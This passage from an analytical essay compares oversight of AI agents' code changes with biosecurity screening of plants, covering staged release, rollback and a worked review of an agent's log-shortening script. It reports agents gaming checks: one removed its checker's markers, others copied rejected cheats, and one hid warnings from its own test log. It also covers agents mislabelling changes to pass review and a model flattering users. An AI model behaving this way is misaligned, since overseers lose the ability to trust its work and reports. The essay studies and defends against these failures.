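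The volume of AI-made changes makes the Australian rule even harder to copy. Assessors there handled close to 1,000 proposals in about six years, whereas agents drafted 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 alone. Spending ten minutes of human attention on each would take about 18 million hours, or a month of full-time work for about 115,000 people. Refusing a change can also do harm. If an agent has written a fix for a security flaw, attackers can keep exploiting the flaw while the fix waits.

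Accepting every change that passes its tests is no better, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of such patches. A more practical default depends on how far a mistake could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. An agent that corrects spelling in a help page could merge its own work after automatic checks. A change should wait for evidence if it alters the agent's instructions, memory or scoring, deletes data, or puts load on a shared system.

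This would work as a permitted list for kinds of change, and Australia's experience with genera suggests keeping the entries narrow. An entry for "changes to test scripts" would be too broad, because it would cover dropping warnings from a test's log as well as renaming the test. A change's category should depend on which files it touches and what it does to them, not on the agent's own description. Otherwise, agents could learn to call their work "tidying" if that gets more of it accepted.

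Some organisations already have rules like these. *Security*, guidance for software teams at the UK environment department, Defra, holds AI-written code to the same standard as code written by people. The code must pass static analysis before anyone merges it, and a person must review it. Security-critical code needs a second reviewer. A person must also approve any AI-proposed action that would write to a database, run a command or merge code.

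Defra has therefore made refusal the default for actions that could do direct damage. This is strict by current standards, since people had reviewed fewer than half of the agent-written pull requests in Amplifying's sample. The log-shortening script could still pass easily, because it contains nothing that static analysis would flag, and a reviewer who checks whether the code is correct will find that it is. At the Australian department, a second scientist checks every weed assessment, but both scientists work from a list of questions about harm. A second software reviewer would probably add more with such a list than without one.

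Reviewers also need a way to end a hold. If they label four-fifths of changes "uncertain", as happened with American wildlife, they will soon have too many to examine, and a manager with a deadline will start approving changes in bulk. A reviewer can state exactly which evidence is missing, as the Australians do, and let the change run in a small, controlled setting while somebody collects that evidence, as APHIS does with its permits.

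### Staged release in software

Software companies often release a change in stages. In a canary release, engineers give the new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users, compare it with the old one and extend it to more users only if nothing goes wrong. Many programs also have feature flags, which are switches that turn a new function off without reinstalling the program.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once instead of in stages, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. A first stage of 1 per cent would have limited the damage to a small fraction of those computers.

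Staged release works less well for harm that depends on scale. Suppose the shopping app that retries every second is on a million phones, and the shared database can absorb 200,000 extra requests a second. A release to 1 per cent of phones adds up to 10,000 requests a second, and a release to 10 per cent adds up to 100,000, so the change passes both stages. The full release adds a million and stops the payroll system. An engineer could have predicted this by plotting the database's load at each stage, but only if somebody had thought to measure the database and enough requests had failed during the trial. The EU guidance makes a similar point about GM organisms, and suggests monitoring for effects that may appear only in large releases.

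AI companies also release models in stages and sometimes withdraw them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release, but that it went ahead because its evaluations looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version. The rollback worked, which supports fast withdrawal. But the staged trial had measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so a longer trial of the same kind might not have helped.

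### Matching the watch to the delay

For software, a fixed period of monitoring is often less useful than a list of events that the change must get through. A payroll change should run through at least one month-end and one tax year-end before anyone calls it safe. Engineers can simulate most of these events instead of waiting for them. For example, they can set a test computer's clock to January 2038 and see within minutes whether a program fails. Ecologists can't test a plant this way, because they can't reproduce the climate of 2038 across a landscape where it could spread.

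That only works for triggers somebody has thought of. For the rest, engineers need the equivalent of general surveillance, which for the retrying app would mean watching for unusual failures in other departments. This may have to continue for years, since flaws in ordinary software packages have often stayed hidden that long. Few companies would watch every change for that long, but they could instead put a time limit on permission, like the EU's ten-year consents. A line in an agent's notes file might expire after six months unless someone confirms that it still helps. This wouldn't detect harm, but it would remove many old lines before conditions make them dangerous.

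### What withdrawal can't undo

Rollback is usually the largest advantage software has over plants, at least for the program itself. Engineers can restore yesterday's version of a script exactly, while nobody can collect every seed a grass has dropped. But the old version may not work with data saved since the change. If a new checkout page saves orders in a different format, for example, yesterday's page may be unable to read them. Engineers can only find out by installing the change in a test environment, letting it write some data, withdrawing it and checking that the old version still runs.

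Other effects remain even after a perfect rollback. If a change exposes customers' medical records for an hour, removing it doesn't retrieve the copies people made. If another model has trained on a faulty agent's output, restoring the agent doesn't alter that model. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a trait can pass from one model to another this way through data that looks meaningless, at least with some training methods. Vaid's agents copied cheats from code that a reviewer had rejected, because the code was still in the shared record.

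Developers may also have built on the change. Suppose an agent makes 50 changes a day and reads the shortened log for 90 days before anyone notices a problem. Restoring the full log takes a minute, but the agent has made 4,500 changes without seeing the missing warnings, and any of them could contain a fault. If each change is labeled with the script version the agent was using, engineers at least know which ones to recheck. EU law requires similar traceability for GM products, but squashed commits often lack even the agent's name.

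### How far the comparison holds

Some differences between software and organisms make changes to software easier to test. An engineer can copy a whole system, release a change into the copy and then delete it. The old and new versions can run on identical inputs, which gives a far better comparison than a field with a GM crop and a similar field without one. A change with no record elsewhere can acquire one overnight by running in a thousand copied projects. One could argue from these advantages that biosecurity rules are too cautious for software, because they exist for organisms that people can neither test at full scale nor take back.

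The argument is convincing for harm that the copies can reproduce. It fails when the copies leave out whatever the harm passes through, such as when a copy of the shopping app doesn't include the payroll department. A thousand copied projects may also share the same omission, in which case they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

Faster testing doesn't clearly give software an advantage either, because agents also produce changes faster, and other agents build on them. Surveyors have years to find a grass that spreads slowly, but an instruction that one agent writes into a shared notes file can influence hundreds of others the same day.

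The most troubling difference is that AI-made changes may adapt to the review itself, whereas a pasture grass hasn't adapted to the WRA's questions. An agent that keeps whatever passes will tend to accumulate changes that pass, whether or not they are sound. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the top-scoring agent had removed the markers its checker relied on. Something similar happened in rice fields, where farmers weeding by hand pulled out the barnyard grass they could recognise and left forms that look like young rice. That took many generations of plants, but an agent can go through a hundred rounds in days.

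Reviewers can make this harder by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and checking a random sample of accepted changes much more thoroughly. The random checks would also let them estimate how many harmful changes get through.

Ecology may offer more than screening rules. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing risk from AI with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three from models of populations and ecosystems. A questionnaire covers one candidate at a time, but these models describe how numbers grow and how groups affect one another, so such indicators might help with risks that come from many systems together, such as a million phones retrying at once. The indicators also use ecology's mathematics without treating a program as a species. They illustrate a method, and they would need to be tested on cases with known outcomes,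 as the WRA has been, before anyone used them to decide on releases.

### One change through a three-outcome screen

The agent that shortened its own test log has submitted the new script, and a reviewer must accept, refuse or hold it. The figures below are invented.

The reviewer first checks the company's permitted list. Agents may rename tests and correct spelling without review, but this change alters what the agent reads on every later task, so it needs an assessment. The reviewer then compares the new script with the old one. The new script touches no other system and runs faster, but it hides information by dropping repeated warnings. The reviewer would have refused it at once if it had hidden failed tests, and accepted it if it had removed only blank lines.

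Nobody knows whether the dropped warnings matter, so the reviewer holds the change and asks for evidence within a week. An engineer runs the old and new scripts on 3,000 stored logs from the past year. The new script drops 41,000 warnings, nine of which had pointed to faults that later reached customers. Seven of the nine concerned a connection that failed twice a day in spring and thousands of times a day by autumn, so the useful information was how often the warning appeared.

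The agent rewrites the script to print each warning once, with the number of times it occurred. The log is still only a quarter of its old length, and all nine warnings are visible. Since the agent revised the script to fix those nine cases, finding them again proves little. The engineer tries the script on another 1,000 logs that were not used in the revision and finds no missed warning that mattered. But the script still removes the order and timing of repeated warnings, and the old logs may not include a fault where those matter.

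The reviewer allows a limited release. The agent uses the new script on ten of its 200 projects, chosen at random, and the full log on the others. The trial lasts ten weeks, which covers two month-ends and a planned update to the company's main software libraries. Engineers practise switching back to the full log before the trial starts. They keep every full log in storage and label each change with the version of the script the agent was using.

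If the ten projects have clearly more faults than the rest, the engineers will restore the old script and recheck the labelled changes. With only ten projects, they could easily miss a small increase. If they see no increase, the reviewer will extend the script to the other projects for a year, after which somebody must renew the permission. The permission will cover only test logs, so an agent will have to apply again to shorten security alerts in the same way. The engineers could still miss a fault that takes three years to appear, but they would have the full logs to trace it and a list of the changes to recheck.
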